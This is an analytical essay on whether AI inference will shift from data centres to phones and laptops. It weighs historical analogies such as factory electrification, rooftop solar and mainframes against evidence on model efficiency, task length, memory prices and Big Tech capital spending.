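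Cars have an especially strong reason to share what they learn, because the most dangerous situations are rare. If one car meets a certain situation once in ten years, a fleet of 4,000 meets it about once a day. A car that learned only from its own driving might first meet it with a passenger on board.

Shared software also spreads mistakes. Waymo recalled its cars after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

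Fleet learning doesn't need a fast or constant connection. A car can upload its recordings and download new software while it charges at the depot, so the company can keep retraining in a data centre without making the car wait for the data centre's response while driving.

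## How does this compare with electricity, computing and other technologies?

A driverless car carries its own computer because it can't wait for results to arrive from elsewhere, and any car carries its engine for much the same reason. Where people can wait, they have often had to choose between making something on the spot and buying it from a large shared plant. Five questions help explain how those choices turned out.

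1. Does large-scale production cost less per unit? If it doesn't, there is little point in sharing a plant.
2. Is delivery cheap? High delivery costs can cancel out the savings of a large plant.
3. Do users need the product only part of the time? If they need it at different times, one shared machine can replace several that would mostly stand idle.
4. Does the product change fast? A large supplier can spread the cost of new equipment over many customers, while a small owner may be stuck with an old machine.
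5. Who gains from control? A supplier may earn more by selling a service than by selling the machine, and a user may pay extra to avoid depending on a supplier.

### How factories stopped generating their own power

Most 19th-century factories made their own mechanical power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the usual American system, in which one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

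Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, but large factories had little reason to buy it. Small steam engines wasted so much fuel that workshops could usually save money by switching to electricity, but mills with large engines could not. Many large factories that did install electric motors generated their own electricity. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in American factories ran on electricity made on site, but by 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utilities.

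Two inventions led to centralised electricity generation. Alternating current, which spread after 1895, made it economical to send electricity over long distances, so one station could reach many more customers. The steam turbine then gave utilities a strong reason to build large stations, because turbines cost less than steam engines for the same output and their unit cost fell faster with size.

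Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, told an audience of engineers that its generating units had grown from 160 kilowatts in 1887 to 35,000 in 1915 (*The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution*, 1916). Before large turbines, engineers had expected to supply the outer districts from small steam stations, each with a range of about three miles. Delivery also got cheaper. In 1900, the company raised the voltage on some of its underground cables from 4,500 to 9,000 volts without replacing them, which halved the current needed to carry the same power and cut losses in the cables to a quarter of what they had been.

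Sharing also reduced the amount of equipment that customers needed. Insull estimated that if every user in the settled parts of the United States had separate equipment, they would need 68 to 70 million horsepower. A shared system would need only about 47 million, because users' demand peaked at different times. Insull was selling electricity and had an incentive to make the saving look large, but his competitors' small plants did leave much of their capacity unused. Giberson (2010), in *The Central Station and the Isolated Plant*, quotes a 1907 article by H. S. Knowlton on how such plants looked to a utility manager, who saw poor supervision and "wretched load factors", meaning that average output was low relative to the maximum.

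Insull could also afford to replace equipment quickly. His company scrapped its first four large turbines, at a cost of more than a million dollars, after better ones came out. He thought the change had paid for itself in about three years. He said that the New York Central railway, which generated its own electricity as a sideline, was still using the type of machine he had thrown away.

### Prices, habits and control

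Factories that already owned generators were slow to switch to utility power. Devine found that few owners wanted to write off working equipment, so utilities did better with firms building new plants and with small firms that had rented power along with their floor space. Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and installed them for free.

Utilities also designed their prices to win over factories that could generate their own power. In *Price Discrimination and the Adoption of the Electricity Demand Charge*, Neufeld (1987) examines the demand charge, a monthly fee based on a customer's peak power draw, which became widespread between 1905 and 1915. Suppose the fee is $2.50 per kilowatt and each kilowatt-hour costs another 5 cents. A customer whose peak is 1 kilowatt and who uses 300 kilowatt-hours in a month pays $17.50, or 5.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A customer with the same peak who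 uses only 50 kilowatt-hours pays $5, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Neufeld concludes that utilities adopted a fee based on each customer's peak use to charge different customers different prices. The fee was the same even if a customer's peak came in the middle of the night, so it did not reflect the capacity that customer needed at busy times. Customers with steady demand got a better deal, and they were also the ones who could keep a private generator busy.

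Insull wanted central stations to produce all the energy a community used. He suspected that regulators would one day order people to stop generating their own, because it was wasteful. He told those who feared such a large monopoly that a state commission would supervise it.

Centralising the electricity supply gave operators more individual control over their machines. As factories stopped generating their own power, they installed more electric motors, and by the 1920s new machines commonly had one each. An operator could start, stop or adjust one machine without affecting the others. Remote AI can work similarly, since millions of people can use one set of weights for completely different jobs.

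### Solar panels on the roof

Rooftop solar has partly reversed the move to central power stations. A panel on a house converts sunlight about as efficiently as the same panel in a field. The rooftop panel costs more to install, but any of its electricity that the household uses doesn't have to be delivered over the grid.

Australia has gone furthest with rooftop solar. pv magazine Australia's *Batteries boom as report reveals challenging times for solar and wind investment* (2026) reports that rooftop panels supplied 13.9% of the country's electricity in 2025, and large solar farms 7.7%. The Clean Energy Council's *Rooftop solar and storage report July to Dec 2025* puts the rooftop share in 2020 at 7.2%. The council, an industry body, points out that the panels' capacity of 28.3 gigawatts exceeds the 22.5 gigawatts of the country's coal-fired power stations, but this comparison overstates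 the panels' contribution because they produce nothing at night.

Batteries can store some of the daytime supply for the evening. According to Energy Connects' *Australia’s World-Leading Solar Drives Residential Battery Boom* (2026), almost a third of Australian homes have solar panels, and households bought more than 180,000 batteries in the second half of 2025, as many as in the previous five years combined.

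The United States has had access to much the same technology, but small solar systems generated only about 2% of its electricity in 2025. They produced about 93 billion kilowatt-hours, compared with 4,429 billion from large plants of all kinds, according to the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency. Sunshine, installation costs, electricity prices and subsidies probably explain more of the gap between the two countries than the panels do.

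Even in Australia, most homes with solar panels stay connected to the grid, and large factories make the panels. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop is in a similar position, because the model runs at home but was trained in a large data centre.

### Grosch's law and the shared mainframe

Early computing had its own argument for large shared machines. In 1953, the computer scientist Herbert Grosch compared a desk calculator, which cost about four cents per multiplication, with a big electronic computer that did a million an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes the rule he drew from such comparisons, now called Grosch's law: to cut the cost of a calculation to a tenth, you need a machine a hundred times as fast.

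Under this rule, the cost of a calculation falls with the square root of the machine's speed. The big computer was 100 times as cheap per multiplication as the desk calculator, so it should have been 10,000 times as fast, which fits if a person with a desk calculator did about 100 multiplications an hour. A machine at twice the price would be four times as fast, so an organisation with money for two small computers would get twice as much computing from one large one, provided enough people shared it.

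The evidence for the law was always thin. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalls plotting his first few points on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, for everything from log tables to ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Kenneth Knight's later analysis of machines from 1944 to 1967 gave a similar result overall, but the data for individual years did not fit the law well, according to Shape of Code.

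By the 1980s, researchers disagreed about whether large computers were still cheaper to use. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the advantage of size described by Grosch's law held among computers of a similar class but not between classes, so the biggest mainframe might be a better buy than a smaller one but not than a microcomputer. *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* (1986) reported that the law no longer applied to minicomputers, the class below mainframes. Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, found no economies of scale at all. A letter in *ACM forum* objected that Mendelson had assumed this result at the start.

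People bought computers without waiting for an answer. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) puts the number of personal computers in use at 2.1 million in 1980, 23.1 million in 1985 and almost 1.2 billion in 2008.

### Koomey's trend and the fixed task

Koomey and colleagues also measured how many calculations a computer could do at full load with one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Between 1946 and 2009 that number doubled every 1.57 years, or about 40 times, a trillionfold improvement. For personal computers alone, it doubled every 1.52 years from 1975.

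Mainframes became more efficient too, so rising efficiency can't by itself explain why computing moved to people's desks. It moved because of the kind of work people wanted to do. If a task needs a fixed number of calculations and the energy per calculation halves every year and a half, the task needs about a hundredth of the energy after ten years. Once a small, cheap machine can keep up with someone typing a letter, a faster one is idle for most of the time between keystrokes.

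Personal computers wasted a lot of capacity. Koomey and colleagues report that typical business servers ran near full load only 5 to 15% of the time, and desktops and laptops usually even less. Sharing machines would have been more efficient, but personal computers had become cheap enough to leave idle, and employees who had one no longer had to wait for the central computing department. Leaving a computer idle has since become cheaper too. Koomey reports in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that efficiency in idle and standby modes improved faster over eight years than efficiency at full load.

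Gains in computers' energy efficiency at full load have slowed. By 2015, efficiency took about 2.5 years to double, according to AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing*. At that rate, it rises 16-fold in ten years, compared with a hundredfold at the earlier rate.

### Back to the data centre

Much personal computing later moved to the cloud. Email, documents and photographs are now mostly kept in data centres, although any phone has enough computing power to handle them. People wanted the same files on every device and wanted to edit documents together, and faster connections made this practical. Providers also benefited, because they could charge subscriptions and update everyone's software at once.

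Cloud companies do have economies of scale, but these differ from the ones Grosch described. Shape of Code attributes them to bulk discounts and spreading fixed costs over many machines. The processors in a data centre are not necessarily better value than the one in a laptop.

Work can also move back and forth inside a single computer, a cycle that the engineers T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described in the 1960s as the "wheel of reincarnation". Early screens went dark unless the computer kept redrawing every point, so engineers added a separate circuit to redraw them from a stored list. They then let the circuit reuse shapes, such as the letter A, and later do the arithmetic for drawing lines. Each addition made sense, but the circuit eventually became a second computer, with so much other work that it needed a simple circuit of its own to redraw the screen.

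Each cycle added another general-purpose computer. The graphics chips that now fill AI data centres have a similar history. They began as specialised hardware for drawing pictures, and programmers later found other uses for them. Moving a job to a new place often adds computing there without removing much from the old one. A phone that takes over dictation may also create new work for a data centre if its owner starts dictating long requests to an AI agent.

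### Cars and animals

A car engine is inefficient by most measures. A power station can produce energy more cheaply, and a car driven for an hour a day sits idle 96% of the time. But delivering power to a moving vehicle is difficult. Trains and trolleybuses take electricity from overhead wires, which restricts them to certain routes. Sharing cars is also harder than sharing generators, because so many people want to drive to work at the same hour.

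A local AI model is partly independent, in the way a car is. A car carries its own engine, but it needs fuel every few hundred kilometres, as well as roads and mechanics, and its owner has to go back to a manufacturer for a better one. Electric cars are slightly more centralised, because a power station turns the fuel into electricity and the battery stores enough for a few days.

An animal comes much closer to being self-contained. It learns with the same brain that controls its body, and a human brain uses about 20 watts. It can also heal a cut on its own. But it still has to find food, and its body eventually wears out, so the species survives only because animals reproduce.

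Animals also can't copy what they have learned directly into another brain, so each young animal has to learn for itself, with whatever help it gets from others. A developer can copy a model's weights to thousands of machines in a day, which is why it makes sense to train one model at great expense and reuse it.

### Will AI follow the mainframe into the home?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue, by analogy with the personal computer, that AI could move out of data centres. Personal computers took over work from mainframes without having to outperform them, once they could meet people's needs with the power available on a desk. By the same reasoning, a local model doesn't have to be as good as a frontier model just to summarise a letter.

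Local models have improved quickly enough to make this plausible. The 5.3-fold rise in intelligence per watt over two years is a doubling every ten months, much faster than Koomey's trend. But most of the rise came from a higher success rate, which can increase only another 1.4-fold before it reaches 100%. After that, gains on the same questions would have to come from lower power use, which alone would have doubled intelligence per watt only every 2.6 years.

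Batching is a serious objection to the analogy. People using the same AI model need the same weights, which is why batching made the B200 about 30 times as efficient per joule as the Mac. A shared computer gains little by processing two people's spreadsheets together, because the sums and the numbers are different.

That may matter little to someone who asks only a few questions. The Mac used about 15,000 joules per question with an 8-billion-parameter model. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is less than a tenth of a cent, so 50 questions a day would cost about $15 a year. People already accept this sort of waste from computers that sit idle. Even a Mac running nonstop at 171 watts, its average in the study with a much larger model, would use only about $300 of electricity a year. The price and speed of a machine with enough memory are bigger obstacles. Someone with enough work to keep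 the Mac busy all day would probably want the answers sooner, and a data centre can provide extra speed for only as long as they need it.

Rapid progress in AI helps both local and remote users. Open-weight models get better without any new hardware, as the owners of 128 GB laptops have found since 2024, so a local user isn't stuck as the New York Central was with its old turbines. But users of a remote model get improvements in both the weights and the chips without buying anything. The standard for a good enough letter or spreadsheet was also fairly stable, whereas people may stop being satisfied with last year's AI model if a better one can find a mistake in a contract that it missed.

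Ownership is another difference. Companies such as Microsoft made a great deal of money by selling copies of software for people to run on their own computers. The leading AI developers mostly sell access and keep the weights of their best models private. Moving AI into the home would therefore depend on open-weight developers, or on device makers such as Apple that can recover the cost of a model through the price of a phone.

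Email and documents have returned to the cloud, which is also a reason to expect some AI to stay there. An assistant that searches ten years of someone's email has less data to move if it runs near where the email is stored. The same reasoning favours a local model for photographs or medical notes that exist only on a phone.

The mainframe analogy is therefore most convincing for short tasks with a stable standard of quality, such as dictation, translation of simple messages and routine summaries. It is weak for long programming jobs and difficult research, where extra computing can still produce noticeably better results.

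### What history can and cannot predict

The table applies the five questions to the main cases, leaving out animals, which don't buy or sell brain power.

| Case | Cheaper at large scale? | Cheap to deliver? | Needed part of the time? | Changes fast? | Who gains from control? | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory power, 1910s | Yes, with turbines | Yes, with alternating current | Yes, at different hours | Yes | Utilities | Increasingly in central stations |
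| Household power, Australia, 2025 | Yes, but less so for solar | No, the grid is a large cost | Yes, often after dark | Slowly | Homes with panels | Roofs and central plants |
| Office computing, 1980s | Disputed | Not over slow lines | Yes | Yes | Employees and their departments | Increasingly on desks |
| Email and shared documents, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Service providers | Mostly data centres |
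| Car engines | Yes | No | Yes, often at the same hours | Slowly | Drivers | In the car |
| Running AI models, 2026 | Yes, through batching | Yes, unless a machine must react at once | Yes | Yes | Developers | Mostly data centres |
| Training AI models, 2026 | Yes | Yes, as a file | Yes, for each new version | Yes | Developers | Data centres |

Running AI models today looks more like factory power in the 1910s than office computing in the 1980s. That could change. If small models became good enough for most work, the lower costs of larger facilities would matter less, as happened with word processing. Training's dependence on data centres is harder to change. Solar panels, personal computers and cars all moved production closer to the user, but very large factories still make the equipment. Similarly, people could run most of their AI at home and still get every new model from a data centre.

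Past technologies are a poor guide to how quickly such a change would happen. The share of factory motors running on purchased electricity rose from 36% to 57% in ten years, while rooftop solar has existed for decades and still supplies only about 2% of American electricity. People at the time also misjudged what was coming. Insull expected central power stations to take over completely, and researchers debating Grosch's law were still studying the prices of old machines when millions of people were buying personal computers.

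It is also easy to choose cases that support either side. Washing machines moved laundry into the home even though they stand idle most of the week, and refrigerators replaced ice deliveries, but piped water still comes from central suppliers. With so few cases and the outcomes already known, almost any pattern can be made to fit. The five questions are more useful for spotting which conditions have changed, such as the price of memory or the size of a useful model, than for predicting which technology AI will resemble.

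## Will cheaper models move AI onto devices, or will demand keep it in data centres?

In 2026, small models got much better, but the memory needed to run them became several times as expensive. People who expect AI to move onto devices emphasise the better models, while those who expect it to stay in data centres answer that users want the newest abilities and use far more computing when it gets cheaper. Both could be right, because devices could take over most of today's tasks while data centres go on growing.

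### Srinivas's case for devices

Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, argued for moving AI onto devices in a podcast interview in January 2026. As Mukesh (2026) reports in *'The Biggest Threat Is...'*, he said the biggest threat to a data centre was that "the intelligence can be packed locally on a chip". He argued that if a phone or laptop could do the work, people would have no reason to send it elsewhere. They would get faster answers and keep their data on the device. He also imagined a "digital brain", a model that learns from its owner and belongs to them. He questioned whether it made sense to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, or even trillions, on data centres that such chips might make unnecessary.

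Srinivas conceded that nobody had yet released a local model that could complete tasks reliably. The Hans India's *Perplexity CEO Warns On-Device AI Could Upend the Data Centre Boom* points out that Perplexity itself depends on data centres. Srinivas's argument also applies only to running models. His "digital brain" would first have to overcome catastrophic forgetting.

### How fast does the same ability get cheaper?

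The best evidence for Srinivas's forecast is that developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability, but estimates of how much less vary greatly.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into a single scale of ability, then compares models' scores with their training computation and release dates. With computation held constant, ability rose by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying computation by about 2.7 raised it by 0.168 units. A year of better methods therefore raised ability as much as using about six times the computation.

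The result is very sensitive to the second number. If it were half as large, the same yearly progress would correspond to a factor of 34. Estimating it from different families of models gave results ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year. For frontier models, the central estimate was ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a much lower rate of 2.1-fold a year. The table shows how long the computation needed for a given ability would take to fall to a hundredth of its original amount at each rate.

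| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Time to fall to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| The same, frontier models | 9-fold | 2.1 years |

In the lowest estimate, about 88% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from changes that help more as the training run gets bigger. The main ones were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Someone training a model with little computing power would have gained much less from them. This matters less for the small models on phones, because large companies train those too.

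All these figures describe training. Cheaper training helps a phone's owner only when developers use it to make small models better.

### The "meek models" argument

Small models may keep improving, but large ones are improving too. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the large models' lead will still eventually shrink to almost nothing. They compare a frontier developer whose budget grows every year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training.

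They measure ability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. A lower loss is better. Their formula for the loss L of a model trained with C operations is

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

No amount of training can remove the 1.7, because even a perfect model can't predict every word. The rest of the loss falls more and more slowly as C grows. $1,000 buys about 10^20 operations, which gives a loss of 2.55.

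Each year, better hardware lets both developers run 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective computation therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The frontier developer also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective computation grows 14-fold. Putting these rates into the formula gives the following results.

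| Years after the start | Frontier training budget | Frontier lead in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The lead is widest after about 3.3 years and falls to half that by about year nine. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school, puts the peak at roughly five years, which doesn't match the paper's own formula and growth rates. With an older formula for the effect of computation, the peak comes after about nine or ten years. The frontier budget can't keep growing this fast, because by year 20 it would be about $110 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues find that the lead changes little if the budget stops growing after five years.

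A second version of the model fits devices better because it covers people who want to run a good AI model without training one. Based on past price falls, Gundlach and colleagues assume that a user's budget of one cent per million tokens buys a model that is in effect nine times as large each year. By their rule, a model ten times as large corresponds to one trained with a hundred times the computation, so this user catches up with the frontier much sooner than the developer with $1,000.

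But "meek" here means cheap, and a cheap model can run anywhere, including in a data centre. The prices that fell were those charged by companies selling tokens from data centres, and some of the savings came from batching and competition, which don't make a model easier to run on a laptop. Someone with a cent can buy a million tokens from a provider. The argument is therefore better evidence that good AI will become cheap than that it will move out of data centres.

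The data are mixed as well. On MMLU-Pro, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come close to the best models at any price. But when Gundlach and colleagues grouped open-weight models by size, the gap between small and large models appeared to be constant or growing, though they call those results inconclusive. Size is the more relevant comparison for devices, because a laptop has a fixed amount of memory.

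### Accuracy can converge while task length doesn't

Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their model covers AI systems that learn from their own attempts at problems, where loss on human text matters less. A follow-up from the same group shows that the answer depends on what the user wants.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap behind the frontier model always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of exam questions a model gets right. Without a ceiling, the gap normally closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation. Raising computation a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations, increases this double logarithm only from 1.30 to 1.41, so the frontier model keeps a lead on almost any useful measure without a ceiling.

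Long tasks show how this happens. Suppose each step of a task has a small chance of going wrong, one mistake ruins the task, and the data-centre model makes a tenth as many mistakes as the on-device model. Then suppose both models improve until they make a tenth as many mistakes as before.

| | Device | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per step, now | 1% | 0.1% |
| Success on a 10-step task | 90.4% | 99.0% |
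| Steps completed half the time | 69 | 693 |
| Mistakes per step, later | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Success on a 10-step task | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Steps completed half the time | 693 | 6,931 |

The data centre's advantage on the short task shrinks from nearly nine percentage points to less than one, but its advantage in task length grows from 624 steps to more than 6,000. Real agents don't follow this calculation exactly, because they can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

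Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours, wants each piece to be right, and will eventually be satisfied with a modest model. The other wants to hand over the longest job possible and will keep noticing what a larger model can do. In chess, modest hardware is already enough for people who only want to beat humans, since a cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion.

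Competition can also keep people paying for slightly better models. If a contract goes to whichever company has the best model, the company with the second-best earns nothing from it, however small the difference. A trader or a lawyer may likewise pay for a small advantage over an opponent. Someone summarising a letter has no opponent and will probably lose interest in better models much sooner.

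### A lag of nine months or three years

Suppose devices can always do what the best data-centre models could do a fixed number of years earlier. Every task those models can do will then eventually be possible on a device. But as long as the best models keep gaining new abilities, some tasks will have become possible too recently for devices to do them, and those will still need a data centre.

If models on devices lag the best models by nine months, a device in December 2026 would run a model as good as the best of March 2026, just before GPT-5.5. If they lag by three years, its model would be as good as the best of December 2023, when OpenAI's best model was GPT-4. Nine months is optimistic for most people, because even models on a top gaming card lagged by about a year on short questions, and those on phones lag by years.

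The share of computing that stays remote also depends on how much computing new tasks need. Suppose useful tasks have appeared at a steady rate since ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, and people keep doing the old ones but move each task to a device as soon as they can, L years after it appears. If every task needs the same amount of computing, the remote share is L divided by the number of years since 2022. If each year's new tasks need twice as much computing as the previous year's, the share soon settles at about 1 − 2^(−L).

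| Computing needed by new tasks | Date | Remote share, 9-month lag | Remote share, 3-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same every year | End of 2026 | 19% | 75% |
| Same every year | End of 2032 | 8% | 30% |
| Doubles every year | End of 2026 | 43% | 93% |
| Doubles every year | End of 2032 | 41% | 88% |

If new tasks are no bigger than old ones, devices gradually take over nearly everything. If the newest tasks are always much bigger, the data centre's share hardly falls after the first few years, even though every task eventually moves to devices. How long each task takes to move then determines whether data centres do about two-fifths of the work or nearly nine-tenths.

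These shares are a lower limit for data centres, because people won't move every task as soon as they can. Some will prefer the faster answers from a data centre, and others will have phones too old to run the models. But if the best models stopped improving, devices would match their ability after nine months or three years, and data centres would have to compete on speed, price and convenience.

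### A million tokens on a laptop

Agents are the clearest example of a new use of AI that needs more computing. Suppose an agent has to write a million tokens to finish a large programming job. A laptop writing 30 tokens a second would need more than nine hours. A data-centre chip serving 64 users at 155 tokens a second each, as in the earlier example, would take about an hour and 50 minutes. A provider could also split some jobs among ten copies of the model and finish them in about 11 minutes.

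Nine hours may be fine for a job that can run overnight. The electricity would cost about 30 cents, at the 171 watts the Mac averaged in the Stanford tests and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A million output tokens from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cost $5. The laptop is therefore a cheap way to do work that can wait, if its model is good enough, although a busy data centre can produce the same output with the same small model for less than six cents.

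The laptop's daily capacity is a harder limit. Running day and night, it generates about 2.6 million tokens a day, enough for two such jobs and part of a third. Finishing ten a day would take four laptops. This calculation does not include the agent's slowdown as its text accumulates.

With agents, a provider's token count can grow much faster than the computing behind it, because most of the tokens may be input that the model has already processed. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens of commands, results and reasoning. It ends with 50,000 tokens of text, but if the software sends the whole history to the model at every step, the model receives about 1.3 million tokens in total. A computer that keeps its KV cache between steps has to process only the new tokens each time.

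If 900,000 of the million tokens were new text to read and only 100,000 were output, the laptop would need about 1.8 hours at the earlier reading speeds for the 30-billion-parameter model. The data-centre chip would need about 12 minutes. The laptop would finish much sooner than in the earlier nine-hour case, but it would still take about nine times as long as the chip.

There are few public figures on how many tokens AI systems use per task. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that, compared with a chat, its agents typically used about four times as many tokens and its systems with several agents about 15 times as many. Those figures come from one company's products, and agents have since taken on much longer jobs. A better measure would count new input, cached input and output separately, for jobs that people have paid for.

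### The price of memory

Local AI also needs devices with enough memory, but data centres bought much of the supply in 2026. iProfesional's *El precio de la memoria pone en jaque a los celulares* reports that Samsung and SK hynix, the two largest memory makers, shifted production towards chips for AI. Memory prices doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then rose another 80 to 90% in the second quarter, to about 3.7 times their level nine months earlier.

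By the third quarter, working memory (DRAM) sold for an average of $1.90 per gigabit, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint quoted by Mathur in *Xiaomi, Vivo, Oppo cut 2027 shipment targets as memory prices soar*. That is about $15 per gigabyte, so increasing a phone's memory from 8 to 16 GB would cost about $122, and the 128 GB in the most expensive MacBook Pro would cost more than $1,900. The average covers all kinds of DRAM, so the price of phone memory may differ.

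The effect has been greatest on cheap phones. Memory and storage chips together made up 20% of the cost of a typical budget phone's parts in the third quarter of 2025, and now make up 54%. iProfesional reports that some brands have started putting recycled memory chips in new phones.

Phone makers could also install less memory. The research firm TrendForce, in a forecast reported in PhoneArena's *2026 horror*, expected some mid-range phones to have 8 GB instead of 12, and the cheapest to go back to 4 GB. A phone with 4 GB has no room for a useful language model, and even 8 GB is tight. Android Authority's *With RAM prices soaring, it's time next-gen phone specs got creative* notes that Google reserves 3 GB on its latest Pixel phones for its on-device model, Gemini Nano, and suggests that many customers would rather use that memory for their apps. TrendForce made its forecast before most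 of the year's phones came out, so it isn't evidence of what manufacturers did.

Sales figures are firmer evidence. Phone shipments in the third quarter fell 20% from a year earlier to 254.7 million, the lowest for a third quarter since 2013. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar fall in shipments of the main chips for phones over the whole year. Apple has also cut its target for 2027 by 5.6%, and Xiaomi by 25%. People who put off buying a new phone keep one with an older chip, so the typical device falls further behind the best one.

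The shortage should end, but probably not soon. Mathur quotes a Counterpoint analyst who expects supply to stay tight because major new factories won't start production until 2028. The Japanese-language article *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (すまほん!!, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to start falling in early 2028, because supply will keep growing while server sales grow more slowly.

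As long as technology companies are buying memory for data centres, they make local AI more expensive. If they built too many data centres and stopped buying, memory would get cheaper, and devices would compete better with data centres at a time when the data centres needed customers.

### Why cheaper AI may use more computing

If a token gets ten times cheaper to produce, people could do the same work with a tenth of the computing, but they could also find more work for models to do. Suppose a law firm pays $1 to have a model check a contract, and has it check only the important ones. At ten cents, the firm might have the model check every contract. At one cent, it might have ten copies check each contract and compare their answers.

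Cheaper models could raise or lower the total demand for computing, depending on whether use grows by more than the price falls. Suppose the price per token falls to a tenth because each token takes a tenth of the computing. If people then use five times as many tokens, the total computing they need halves. If they use 20 times as many, it doubles. Economists call this kind of increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

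Demand for dictation is unlikely to grow this way, because people can talk for only so many hours a day. Demand for programming agents could grow much further, because a company may have years of software work waiting that it couldn't afford before, and a person doesn't need to read each token an agent writes. So the tasks that suit a device best often have a natural limit, while those with room to grow are more often long ones that suit a data centre.

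Local AI can also create work for data centres. Someone might use a free model on their laptop to sort thousands of documents, then send the 50 hardest to a frontier model in a data centre. Without the free model, they would not have started the job.

Meta expects both lower costs and more computing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the company's forecast that its Muse model will become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the same quarter, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion. This doesn't prove that cheaper tokens cause more use, because models have also become more capable and better known. To separate those causes, a provider would have to cut the price of an unchanged model for only some customers, then compare how much each group used it.

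### What the spending plans assume

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald, who writes a commentary on the industry, puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January, and thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. These totals also include computers for training models and things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

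Current demand seems strong. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73% of the companies expected to raise it over the next year.

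However, those customers had no equally good device to use instead of a data centre. Their demand shows that they want AI and, for now, buy it from data centres, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if a $3,000 laptop could do the same work.

Investors are less confident. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Those four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than the $542.9 billion of cash their businesses generated, according to a Reuters calculation cited in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. They can't keep increasing spending at this pace unless revenue catches up or they can keep borrowing.

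The companies don't need today's AI tasks to stay in data centres for as long as the equipment lasts, provided new uses appear at least as fast as the old ones move to devices. Google expects its servers to be useful for six years, so one installed now has to earn money until about 2032. If devices are nine months behind the best models, they will be able to do everything those models do today well before the end of 2027, and the server would then need newer tasks for about five more years. If devices are three years behind, the server would keep its original tasks for half its life.

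### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose data centres now do 95 of every 100 units of AI computing. If total use grows tenfold and their share falls to 40%, they will do 400 units, more than four times as much as before. With tenfold growth, they would do less work than now only if their share fell below 9.5%. Srinivas's prediction that devices will take over much of AI could therefore come true without any data centres closing.

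Nobody has a reliable count of what share of AI use now runs on devices. Providers can count the tokens they process, but a model can run on a laptop without usage data being sent to anyone. The share also depends on whether we count runs or computing. Phones may already run models more often than data centres do, since a keyboard can use one to suggest a word after every tap, but each of those runs takes very little computing.

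A rough calculation suggests that the share of language-model use that runs locally is still small. Matching OpenAI's figure of 21.6 trillion tokens a day for outside software would take 8.3 million laptops, each writing 30 tokens a second around the clock, or 600 million laptops if each ran for only 20 minutes a day. The true number would be lower, because OpenAI's count probably includes many tokens that its models only read, and laptops read tokens faster than they write them. But the figure covers only one company and leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly.

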